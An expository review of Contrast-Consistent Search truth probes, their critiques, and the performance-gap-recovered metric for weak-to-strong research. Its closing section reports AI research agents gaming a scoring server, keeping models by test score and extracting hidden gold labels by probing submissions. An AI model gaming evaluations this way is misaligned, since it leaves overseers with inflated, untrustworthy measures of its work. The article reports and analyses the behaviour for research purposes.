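| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The abstract reports that CCS beat zero-shot accuracy by 4% on average across six models. That figure uses calibrated zero-shot accuracy as the baseline and averages only five models. Burns and colleagues left out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, which inflated its zero-shot score. Leaving it out was reasonable, but including it would shrink the lead of CCS over calibrated zero-shot from 4.0 points to 1.2. They kept UnifiedQA, which had been trained on one of the ten datasets, because they did not expect this to make an important difference.

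Logistic regression was 16.5 points above the calibrated baseline. CCS closed 4.0 points of that gap, about 24%, leaving 12.5. Its lead over the baseline ranged from 12.7 points on T5 to −2.2 on RoBERTa. A simpler label-free method, which sorts the pairs along the direction in which z⁺ − z⁻ varies most, averaged 70.1%, about a point below CCS.

The four-point lead is unlikely to come from the particular questions sampled. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of each average at no more than about 0.8 points, based on 3,800 test questions. That error doesn't account for the choice of models, and five models is a small sample when the lead varies so much between them.

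CCS came closer to the skyline on sensitivity to prompt wording. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts averaged 6.1 points for the calibrated baseline, 3.2 for CCS and 2.4 for logistic regression.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still worked when the model's answers got worse. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% and logistic regression from 89.8% to 90.1%, so both methods could still recover the answers from the activations. This is limited evidence about lying, since correct answers in the added text had a similar effect, and Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the prompts may have hurt accuracy simply because they were unusual.

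### The remaining gap

Burns and colleagues listed closing the gap to logistic regression among several "straightforward improvements" for future work. Most of the 12.5-point gap probably came from how CCS chose its probe. Some may come from logistic regression's ability to weight z⁺ and z⁻ separately, while CCS uses the same θ for both. The loss is clearest on T0, where the model's own answers were 90.5% correct and CCS reached 77.6%.

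CCS also did poorly on some later benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that it reached 67% accuracy on solutions to mathematical word problems, 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions and 53% on judging replies from an AI assistant, even though labels were used to choose the layer and the reading.

Burns and colleagues wrote that CCS can work only if a supervised probe could succeed on the same activations. They split this condition into two requirements. The language model must be capable of judging whether a statement is true, and it must actually do so while processing that statement. They said it was unclear exactly when both hold. In his essay, Burns worried about the second requirement in particular, because a future model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to the truth of a sentence it is given. Logistic regression could test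 the condition on the ten datasets, but researchers can't run that test on questions beyond human ability because they have no labels to train the regression on.

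## Why the gap did not close: tests of truth probes in 2023

In 2023, other researchers found that the CCS training objective doesn't single out truth, which helps to explain the 12.5-point gap between CCS and logistic regression. Simpler methods came within a point or two of CCS's average accuracy, and when a dataset contained a feature more prominent than truth, CCS often detected that feature. In most of these tests, probes trained with labels on the same activations kept working, so the activations still contained the answers.

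### Random probes and orthogonal probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger compared CCS with untrained probes that had random weights. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and kept only the datasets on which a labelled linear probe reached at least 90% accuracy. The random probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, partly because labels were used to choose between each probe's two readings.

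The rest comes from the activations. Suppose a random probe reads the differences z⁺ − z⁻, where truth accounts for some of the variation and normally distributed noise in many other directions accounts for the rest. Under the better reading, the probe's average accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(r)/π, where r² is the variance due to truth divided by the variance due to everything else. The average is 75% if truth accounts for half of the variation (r = 1), but only 57% if it accounts for 5%. A score of 75% therefore suggests that truth, or something closely correlated with it, was very prominent on these datasets. Burns made a similar point in a reply under Roger's post, where he doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. He reasoned that UnifiedQA's training on question answering should make truth unusually prominent.

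Burns also disagreed with Roger's summary that CCS did not beat random probes by a huge margin. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Both descriptions are fair. Random probes had already covered 25 of the 45 percentage points between guessing and 95%, and training added the other 20.

Roger also tested whether CCS finds the only accurate direction. Following an idea of Nora Belrose's, he trained 20 CCS probes one after another, requiring each probe's weights to be orthogonal (at right angles) to those of all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where excluding the original direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Burns had hoped that only a few truth-like features would satisfy the objective, so that a little extra information could pick out the model's beliefs. Roger thought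 this would take much more information, because combinations of accurate probes are often accurate too, and including or leaving out each of the 20 gives about a million combinations.

However, Roger also found that removing a single direction from the activations made both CCS and logistic regression fall to about 50%. He used labels to average the activations of the true statements and those of the false statements, then removed the direction of the line between the two averages. A simple example shows how this is compatible with finding 20 good probes. Suppose every true statement has the activations (1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first number is perfect, and so is an orthogonal probe that reads only the second. But the statements differ only along the diagonal, so removing that direction moves every point to (0, 0).

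Burns took this result as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. He suspected that the 20 probes sort questions into much the same two groups, since many different boundaries can separate two distant clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions. The accuracies partly support his view, because probes that score 92% and 91% on the same questions must agree on at least 83% of them. But Roger did not report how often the probes disagreed, and they could still diverge on new kinds of question. The supervised probe, logistic regression, is not unique either, since removing its direction left about as much information behind as removing the CCS direction.

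The probes were also less consistent than one would expect from the objective. Roger found that the CCS loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.4. The probes had overfitted, and they often rated both halves of a pair true or both false. They still tended to answer correctly because they were usually more confident about the half they had right. Burns replied that he cared mainly about accuracy, and that researchers could train on the questions they wanted answered, since CCS needs no labels.

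Roger added a short phrase after the answer, such as "That's right!", and took activations from GPT-J's last layer. CCS did much worse, but its skyline, logistic regression, was unaffected. CCS did better on activations from eight layers earlier. Roger speculated that the last layer of a model like GPT-J keeps mainly what the model needs to predict the next word, though he could not explain why logistic regression still worked there. On UnifiedQA, the added phrases made no difference.

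### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Burns and colleagues had already tested it on the differences z⁺ − z⁻, along with a method that looks for a direction in which the differences form two tight clusters. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of these results, according to which contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning accounted for most of CCS's accuracy. PCA reached 97% of CCS's accuracy and the clustering method 98%. These percentages come from an earlier version of the results table, in which the average accuracies were 71.2% for CCS, 69.8% for clustering and 69.2% for PCA. The current version gives PCA 70.1%.

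CCS and PCA both answer "yes" when θ·(z⁺ − z⁻) is above zero. They differ only in how they choose θ, so the difference in their scores measures what the CCS objective adds.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give a derivation that explains why the scores are so close. For a direction θ, let X = θ·z⁺ and Y = θ·z⁻. PCA chooses the θ that maximises the variance of X − Y, which expands to:

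Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] − (E[X] − E[Y])²

Here E is the average over all questions. Normalisation makes E[X] and E[Y] zero, so the last term disappears. E[X²] + E[Y²] is large when the direction places statements far from the threshold, much like the confidence loss in CCS. The term −2E[XY] is large when the two halves of a pair fall on opposite sides, much like the consistency loss. The variance is 4 if X is 1 and Y is −1 on half of the questions and the reverse on the other half, and it is 0 if X always equals Y.

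PCA can go wrong because it adds these terms together. Suppose X and Y are unrelated along some other direction, and each has a variance of 3. The variance of X − Y is then 6, so PCA ranks this direction above the perfectly consistent one, where the variance is 4.

Schouten and Bloem found failures of this kind in Llama 2 7B. With activations from the answer itself, PCA came within about a point of the median CCS score on seven of nine datasets, though both methods were close to chance on two of these. With activations from the full stop after the answer, PCA dropped to 56%, 51% and 53% on three datasets where CCS scored 92%, 98% and 93%. On all three, a lower-ranked principal component separated true from false with at least 92% accuracy. The CCS objective therefore helped when truth was present in the activations but was not the largest source of variation.

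Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer to a question more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, PCA and k-means clustering (which divides the differences into two groups around two centres) did as well as CCS or better across layers, and varied less from one random start to the next.

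### Other features that satisfy the objective

Farquhar and colleagues proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h achieves zero loss.

- The consistency loss is (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − h)² = 0.
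- The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.
- The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h.

This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers report whether each question mentions an animal.

Their other theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing the loss. The change replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on the questions whose answers are to be reversed. This flips the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so its square, the consistency loss, stays the same. The original confidence loss is low only when one of the probabilities is near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetric version that is also low when one is near 1. The replacement does not change this symmetric loss either.

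The theorems cover probes of any form, but CCS trains linear probes, which cannot produce every pattern of answers. This restriction is weak on small datasets. GPT-J's activation vectors have more dimensions than the original training sets have statements, so a linear probe can generally fit almost any pattern on the training questions. The pattern will carry over to new questions only if it follows a feature that the activations represent. Farquhar and colleagues note that the choice among such features depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and that no argument guarantees the chosen feature will be truth.

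A stricter objective could rule out some of these features, for instance by requiring consistent answers about combined statements. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove trivial features but not the beliefs of people the model imitates. A language model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups or believers in a superstition think, and those beliefs can also be consistent. Burns expected so few such features that researchers could list them and find the model's own beliefs, while Farquhar and colleagues expected many. Nobody counted them in the 2023 experiments.

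### Experiments with distracting features

To see what CCS detects in practice, Farquhar and colleagues changed the prompts in three of the original datasets. They tested Chinchilla, T5 and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They reported results from all 50 random starts for each method, not only the one with the lowest loss.

In the test that added "Banana" or "Shed" to movie reviews, PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word. The results of CCS varied with its starting weights, and many of the 50 probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

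CCS can detect the added word even though it appears in both halves of a contrast pair. A probe that responded only to "Banana" would give both halves the same probability and have a high consistency loss, but Laurito and colleagues explain that models may also represent combinations of features. Suppose one direction has the value +1 for "positive" followed by "Banana" and for "negative" followed by "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The two halves of a "Banana" pair then have values +1 and −1, and the halves of a "Shed" pair have −1 and +1. Each group of statements averages zero, so normalisation does not remove this direction. A probe along it is confident and consistent, but its answers depend only on the added word.

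In another version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random to be positive or negative. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. The instruction-tuned T5 showed the same pattern only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than a representation of Alice's belief.

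Farquhar and colleagues then made Alice's opinion implicit. In a task about the topics of short texts, the solved examples showed her answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she refused to label as such because she opposed capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did well on other topics but gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

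Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this last result on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model a tenth the size of Chinchilla. No CCS probe followed Alice's answers, although the model itself did. Its direct answers on company texts fell from 96% correct to 39% when the examples showed Alice's bias, while PCA on the activations scored 100%. CCS was meant for cases like this, where the activations contain the correct answer but the output is wrong. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the smaller model did not represent Alice's bias clearly enough to distract the probes.

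Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression worked well in all their experiments. On T5 and the topic dataset, it solved the task even though every label-free method was near chance. However, they report its accuracy on the questions it was trained on, and overfitting can inflate that figure. Laurito and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest, so their experiments allow a better comparison. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on Mistral 7B.

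| Prompt | Logistic regression | CCS | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a random word added | 94 | 53 | 51 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion added | 85 | 56 | 68 |
| True-or-false claims, plain prompt | 81 | 66 | 66 |
| Same claims, told to answer literally and avoid myths | 81 | 73 | 79 |
| Same claims, with those instructions given to "Professor Smith" | 81 | 76 | 79 |

With a random word added, the supervised probe scored more than 40 points higher than both label-free methods, which had failed to find a feature that was present in the activations.

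The last three rows of the table have no planted distraction. The supervised probe scored 81% with every prompt, while PCA trailed it by 15 points with the plain prompt and 2 points with the other two. Changing the wording made truth easier for PCA to find but did not affect the supervised probe's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity to wording in Chinchilla on questions that invite common misconceptions. A researcher without labels has no good way to know which wording to use.

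### Unbalanced answers

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains why CCS can fail without balancing. If most of the "yes" statements are true, their average contains part of the truth feature as well as the effect of the final word, so subtracting that average during normalisation removes both.

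The size of the effect depends on π, the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". Suppose the truth feature is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. After normalisation, the difference between the halves of a pair along this feature is 4(1 − π) when the answer is "yes" and −4π when it is "no", so the variance of the difference is 16π(1 − π).

| Share of "yes" answers | Difference when "yes" is correct | Difference when "no" is correct | Variance |
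|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

When 90% of the answers are "yes", most pairs are so close to the zero threshold that a little noise can reverse the answer, even if the probe's direction is exactly right. The truth feature also has only 36% of the variance it has in a balanced dataset, so a label-free method is more likely to find a different feature. If every answer is "yes", the two groups do not differ on average along the truth direction.

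The post tested the effect by removing examples of one answer from the original datasets. Accuracy and AUROC both dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80 on movie reviews and 10/90 on a dataset about whether one passage implies another. Because AUROC dropped, moving the threshold would not fully fix the problem. Performance on some other datasets held up surprisingly well.

Normalisation does not harm logistic regression in the same way, because it shifts all the statements in a group by the same amount, and a supervised probe can undo the shift by changing its constant. The post gives the example of asking whether an AI system's proposed plan would be catastrophic, where almost every answer should be "no". Canavan and colleagues later included heavily unbalanced data in their tests.

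### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair, which cancels most of what differs between the halves, including which one is true. They then grouped pairs with similar averages and normalised each group separately. If the grouping separates the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews, the normalisation removes the combined feature that had misled the probes, because that feature is constant for each half within a group. The method assumes that the averages carry no information about truth.

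With random words added, this cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of PCA from 51% to 81%, against a skyline of 94%. PCA thus closed 30 points of its 43-point gap to the skyline. Both methods still scored below Mistral's direct answers, which were 86% correct on the reviews without the added words. With Alice's opinion added, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, against a skyline of 85%, but PCA gained only a point. Results on five other models were broadly similar, except that normalisation made probes worse on Phi-2 with Alice's opinion.

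Cluster normalisation changed no score on the true-or-false claims by more than a point, because there was no distracting feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues also say it does not address the problem of distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS objective with one that has an exact solution. Their method finds the direction along which adding the two halves of each pair reduces the variance most, compared with the variance of the separate statements. In the PCA notation, this means making E[XY] as negative as possible, so the method keeps the consistency term −2E[XY] and drops the confidence terms E[X²] + E[Y²]. In the example where PCA prefers an inconsistent direction by 6 to 4, this method scores that direction 0 and the consistent one 2. Finding the best direction is an eigenvalue problem, a standard linear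 algebra calculation that needs no random starting weights.

The method scored 93%, 99% and 93% on the three datasets where PCA had failed at the full stop. It matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable. Where CCS depended on its random start, the new method scored between the best and worst of the 30 CCS runs. It is therefore more predictable than CCS but doesn't raise the best accuracy. Schouten and Bloem compared it with other label-free methods but not with a supervised probe, so their results don't show how much of the gap to a skyline remains.

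The calculation also produces a ranked list of directions, which can show that a dataset contains more than one contrasting feature. On COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions, the top direction predicted truth with only 53% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the most extreme values and found that this direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The next direction predicted truth with 70% accuracy. The best of 30 CCS runs had reached 68%, which they took as a sign that the model could do the task. Picking the 70% direction and the 68% run required labels, so both scores are skylines from oracle selection, and a fully supervised probe might score higher.

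Bashkansky et al. also improved CCS on autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, as GPT-J does. They added early-exit baselines, which take the model's answer from an intermediate layer, to find out where CCS improves on them. A stronger baseline reduces the headroom before any new method is tried.

### How much the CCS objective added

By a rough estimate from the averages in the current CCS table, PCA on contrast pairs closed 2.9 points, or about 18%, of the 16.5-point gap between calibrated zero-shot prompting and logistic regression. Replacing PCA with the CCS objective closed another 1.1 points, or about 7%.

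The 1.1-point difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 0.8 that Burns and colleagues gave for each average. It also understates what CCS can add in some settings, since CCS beat PCA by 36 to 47 points on the three datasets where PCA failed at the full stop. The consistency loss, which expresses the idea behind CCS, seems to account for little of this advantage, because the confidence loss alone did almost as well in Schouten and Bloem's tests.

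Optimising the same objective better was unlikely to recover the remaining 12.5 points, because a probe can reach a lower loss without tracking truth any better. Progress required another way to pick out the intended feature, such as cluster normalisation when the distraction was visible in the activations, or a few labels when it wasn't.

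## Reporting the fraction of the gap recovered

Researchers often report a method's position between its baseline and its skyline as the fraction of the gap recovered. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI made this a standard score in December 2023, under the name performance gap recovered (PGR), in their study of strong language models that learn from weaker ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) calls PGR a commonly adopted criterion, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic had AI agents try to raise it. The fraction lets researchers compare tasks with different scales, but it depends heavily on the choice of baseline and becomes unstable when the baseline and skyline are close.

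### The weak floor and the strong ceiling

The weak-to-strong experiments are an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, with a small model in place of the people. PGR's baseline, the weak floor, is the small model's score, and its skyline, the strong ceiling, is the large model's score when trained on gold labels. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each labelled dataset in half. They trained the small model on the gold labels of the first half, then used it to label the second half for the large model. The weak floor comes from a different model than the one being evaluated, whereas the baseline for CCS was the same model's own answers.

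Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task: 22 language classification datasets, predicting the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred.

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | PGR with an added technique |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
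| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | Higher, when models of intermediate size pass the labels up in steps |
| Preferred replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points higher |

The technique for the language datasets added a loss that rewards the large model for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. It raised the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and largest student from about 25% to nearly 80%.

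On chess, PGR fell as the large model grew. The model's accuracy may not have fallen, because a larger model usually has a higher ceiling, and PGR shrinks if the ceiling rises while accuracy stays the same.

For the preference task, Burns and colleagues first trained the large model to continue the text of the conversations, without using the preferences. This also helped the model trained on gold labels, so they added the same step to the ceiling model's training before computing PGR. If the floor is 60%, and the extra step raises the method to 69% and the ceiling from 75% to 78%, PGR would be 60% with the old ceiling and 50% with the new one.

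The fraction recovered also depends on the choice of supervised oracle. On some of the language datasets, fine-tuning with gold labels averaged 82%, and a linear probe trained on gold labels averaged 72%. With a floor of 62%, a method that scored 67% would have recovered a quarter of the gap to the fine-tuned model but half of the gap to the probe.

Burns and colleagues also measured how much a leak of gold labels can raise PGR. Training a large model for too long on weak labels makes it imitate the supervisor's errors, so they tried stopping when accuracy on the gold test labels was highest. Compared with the end of training, this raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 points on the language datasets. They called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method. The gain is probably larger than many of the differences between published methods, so a comparison of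 PGR values needs to include how each method chose its stopping point.

### How the floor changes the fraction

In the results of Burns and colleagues, CCS's average accuracy recovers 24% of the gap when measured from calibrated zero-shot prompting, 40% when measured from plain zero-shot prompting, and 63% when measured from guessing. The table gives the same calculation for each model.

| Model | From guessing (50%) | From zero-shot | From calibrated zero-shot |
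|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 41% | 10% | −14% |
| DeBERTa | 79% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 42% | 34% | 26% |
| T5 | 62% | 55% | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 81% | 41% | 18% |
| Average of the five fractions | 61% | 39% | 20% |
| Fraction from the average scores | 63% | 40% | 24% |
| T0 (not in the averages) | 68% | −396% | Undefined |

The choice of floor also changes how the models rank. CCS recovers the largest fraction of the gap on UnifiedQA when the floor is guessing, but the second smallest, ahead of only RoBERTa, when the floor is calibrated zero-shot. UnifiedQA already answers well when prompted, so most of the 81% reflects accuracy it can reach without CCS.

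For someone deciding whether to use a label-free method, the most informative floor is the best alternative that also needs no labels. Guessing is a reasonable floor for measuring how much of the information in the activations a method can extract. PGR uses the weak supervisor's score as its floor, which can hide a good alternative. On chess puzzles, some large models trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than they did without fine-tuning. Such a model can still have a positive PGR, because the formula leaves out its zero-shot score.

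*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio, which compares weak-to-strong training with using the weak supervisor's gold labels to train the strong model directly. It divides the excess error of a strong model trained on that small labelled set by the excess error of the weak-to-strong model, where excess error is the error beyond the best achievable. A ratio below 1 means that training directly on the gold labels would have been more accurate and taken less compute. The paper also writes PGR in terms of excess error, which gives the same value because the best achievable error cancels out.

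Some researchers replace the skyline with a perfect score. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) studied a model that trains on its own answers. Because categories of problems with low starting scores tend to gain more raw points for the same effort, the paper divided each category's improvement by the distance from its starting score to 100%. This reduces the bias but may not remove it, so the experiment included a control category with a similarly low start. With a perfect score as the ceiling, CCS recovered 12% of the gap from calibrated zero-shot. This gap includes questions that even a labelled probe could not answer.

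### Undefined and negative values

For T0, the fraction is undefined when calibrated zero-shot is the baseline, because that baseline equals the skyline. With plain zero-shot as the baseline, the gap is 2.6 points and CCS scores 10.3 points below the baseline, so the fraction is −396%. Its size is due as much to the small gap as to CCS's poor result.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) shows this effect clearly because it reports accuracy next to each PGR value. Guo and Yang fine-tuned strong models on weak labels for four pairs of models and four datasets. On moral judgements, Llama 3 8B scored 60.5%, against 79.0% for its weak supervisor and a ceiling of 86.5%, for a PGR of −2.44. On mathematical word problems, with a different supervisor, it scored 9.2%, against 11.6% for the supervisor and a ceiling of 12.6%, for a PGR of −2.43.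 The two PGR values are almost equal, but the model fell 18.5 points below its supervisor on moral judgements and 2.4 points below on word problems.

If the floor is higher than the ceiling, the fraction has the wrong sign. In two of the 16 combinations, the weak supervisor outscored the strong model trained on gold labels, and Guo and Yang marked PGR as invalid. In one of these, on a commonsense dataset, the floor was 89.4% and the ceiling was 89.1%. A method that scored 90.0% would beat both but have a PGR of −2, while plain fine-tuning on weak labels, which scored 86.6%, would have a PGR of about +9 despite being worse than both.

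Leaving such cases out is sensible, but then even the best result on that dataset does not affect the average PGR.

### Averaging across tasks

The two rows of averages in the CCS table differ because they weight the models differently. The average of the five fractions counts every model equally. The fraction computed from average scores weights each model by its headroom, so T5, with 25.8 points, counts almost three times as much as UnifiedQA, with 9.4. Both methods are valid, but readers can't compare 20% in one paper with 24% in another without knowing which method each paper used.

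The choice matters much more when some fractions are extreme. For plain fine-tuning on weak labels, nine of Guo and Yang's 14 valid PGR values are positive, and three are between −2.2 and −2.5. The median is 0.20, the mean is −0.38, and the total gain divided by the total headroom is −0.11. A reader could conclude from the same 14 results that weak supervision usually helps or that it does harm on average.

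Guo and Yang's method asks the weak model each question several times, with the answer choices reordered or the wording changed, and trains only on the half of the questions where the weak model's answers agree most. This raised the mean PGR from −0.38 to 0.27, but the median only from 0.20 to 0.28. Most of the gain in the mean comes from a few combinations in which filtering prevented a very bad result, which is a real benefit but not a general improvement.

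In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues took the median over the 22 language datasets. A few datasets with tiny gaps hardly affect the median, but it also hides datasets on which a method fails badly.

### Sampling error

Every score comes from a limited number of test questions, and the fraction combines the errors of three scores. Let m, s and b be the scores of the method, the skyline and the baseline, and let R = (m − b)/(s − b). Small errors δm, δs and δb in the scores change R by about

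δR ≈ [δm − R·δs − (1 − R)·δb] / (s − b)

The terms come from differentiating R with respect to each score. An error that raises the skyline stretches the gap and lowers R in proportion to R. An error that raises the baseline shrinks both the gain and the gap, and lowers R in proportion to 1 − R. If the three errors are independent, their variances add:

Var(R) ≈ [Var(m) + R²·Var(s) + (1 − R)²·Var(b)] / (s − b)²

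With 400 test questions, as in most of the CCS datasets, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points. Suppose all three scores have this standard error.

- With 16.5 points of headroom and R = 0.24, the standard error of R is about 0.18. A 95% interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.59.
- With 3 points of headroom and R = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.94, so the data say almost nothing about the fraction.

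The 24% in the CCS table is more precise because it averages many datasets. Burns and colleagues gave a standard error of 0.8 points for the averages, which makes the standard error of R about 6 percentage points. R varies more than this between models. The five fractions have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so their average of 20% has a standard error of about 10 points as an estimate for similar models.

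The formula usually overstates the error from sampling questions, because researchers score the method, skyline and baseline on the same test questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all three scores. In the expression for δR, the coefficients 1, −R and −(1 − R) sum to zero, so an error shared equally by all three scores cancels. If the scores have equal variances and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors above fall by about 30%, to 0.13 and 0.66.

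A paired bootstrap takes these correlations into account without estimating them:

1. Draw 400 questions at random from the 400 test questions, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute m, s and b on this same drawn set, using the answers that each method has already given.
3. Compute R, then repeat the whole procedure several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the R values as the interval.

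Drawing separate questions for each score would throw away the correlation. If several questions share a passage, each draw should take the whole group.

Bootstrapping does not make R reliable when the headroom is small. With 3 points of headroom and a correlation of 0.5, about one resample in ten would have a skyline at or below the baseline, and R would jump to a huge value or change sign. Separate intervals for the gain, m − b, and the headroom, s − b, are clearer in that case. Resampling questions also leaves out the variation from training. CCS depends heavily on its random starting weights, so its interval should also cover several training runs.

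### When raw scores are needed

The three raw scores take up little space and let a reader compute the fraction from any floor. They are essential when the headroom is small compared with the error in the scores, when the method falls below the baseline, or when a paper compares fractions across tasks with different headroom. Recovering half of a 2-point gap gives the same fraction as recovering half of a 30-point gap, but only the 15-point gain is likely to matter in use.

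The number of test questions is a rough guide to whether a fraction is worth reporting. For independent scores with accuracies near 70%, a standard error of 0.1 in R requires about 1,300 questions when R is 0.24 and the headroom is 16.5 points. When R is 0.5 and the headroom is 3 points, it requires about 35,000, which few benchmarks have.

PGR needs the same care when scores are low. In one of Guo and Yang's experiments on mathematical word problems, the floor was 5.8% and the ceiling 7.4%. Filtering on a sample of the same size as the baseline's training data gave 6.5%, a PGR of 0.43. On a test of 1,000 questions, the gain over the floor would be seven questions, about one standard error of a single score.

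### Agents that optimise the score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, search for ways to raise PGR. The agents proposed methods, ran the training and shared results on a forum. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The agents had no access to the gold labels. They sent their test predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

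Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days (800 agent-hours) for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts from a CCS probe on the strong model. It uses the weak labels to decide which side of the probe means "true", and gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak model agree.

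Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports how two of the agents' methods did on new tasks when their settings could be retuned but the methods themselves could not be changed.

| Method | Chat preferences | Checking maths solutions | Checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not given | 0.75 | Below 0 |

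The 0.47 on code was still about double the best human-tuned result there. According to Wen and colleagues, the second method relies on the strong model's zero-shot answers, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

A larger-scale trial was less successful. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical post gives its PGR as 0.78, so the trial does not show how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit good enough predictions from the larger model, and they tried only a simple way of asking it to choose between two replies.

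The server allowed unlimited submissions, and the agents found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next. Others recovered gold labels from the server by changing the answer to one test question and checking whether PGR went up. Because each question had only two possible answers, one comparison revealed the label. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 15-point gap, each corrected answer adds about 0.007 to PGR. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this only at very strict limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

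The data contained shortcuts too. In the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and in the coding task, agents could run the code against tests. These shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside to check generalisation, since those questions had the same patterns. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task. PGR counts a correct answer the same whether it came from the strong model's knowledge or from running the code, so a high PGR alone is weak evidence that a method elicits what the model knows.

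Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue more generally in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimising research for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. In early automation, they say, people have to judge whether agents are improving the property researchers care about or only the number used as a proxy for it. Later, agents may also invent the metrics, and Bowkis and colleagues give PGR as an example of the kind of metric they mean. PGR is easy to compute, but people still have to judge whether a high PGR between two small models predicts anything about people supervising a far more capable system, because no test set can settle that.

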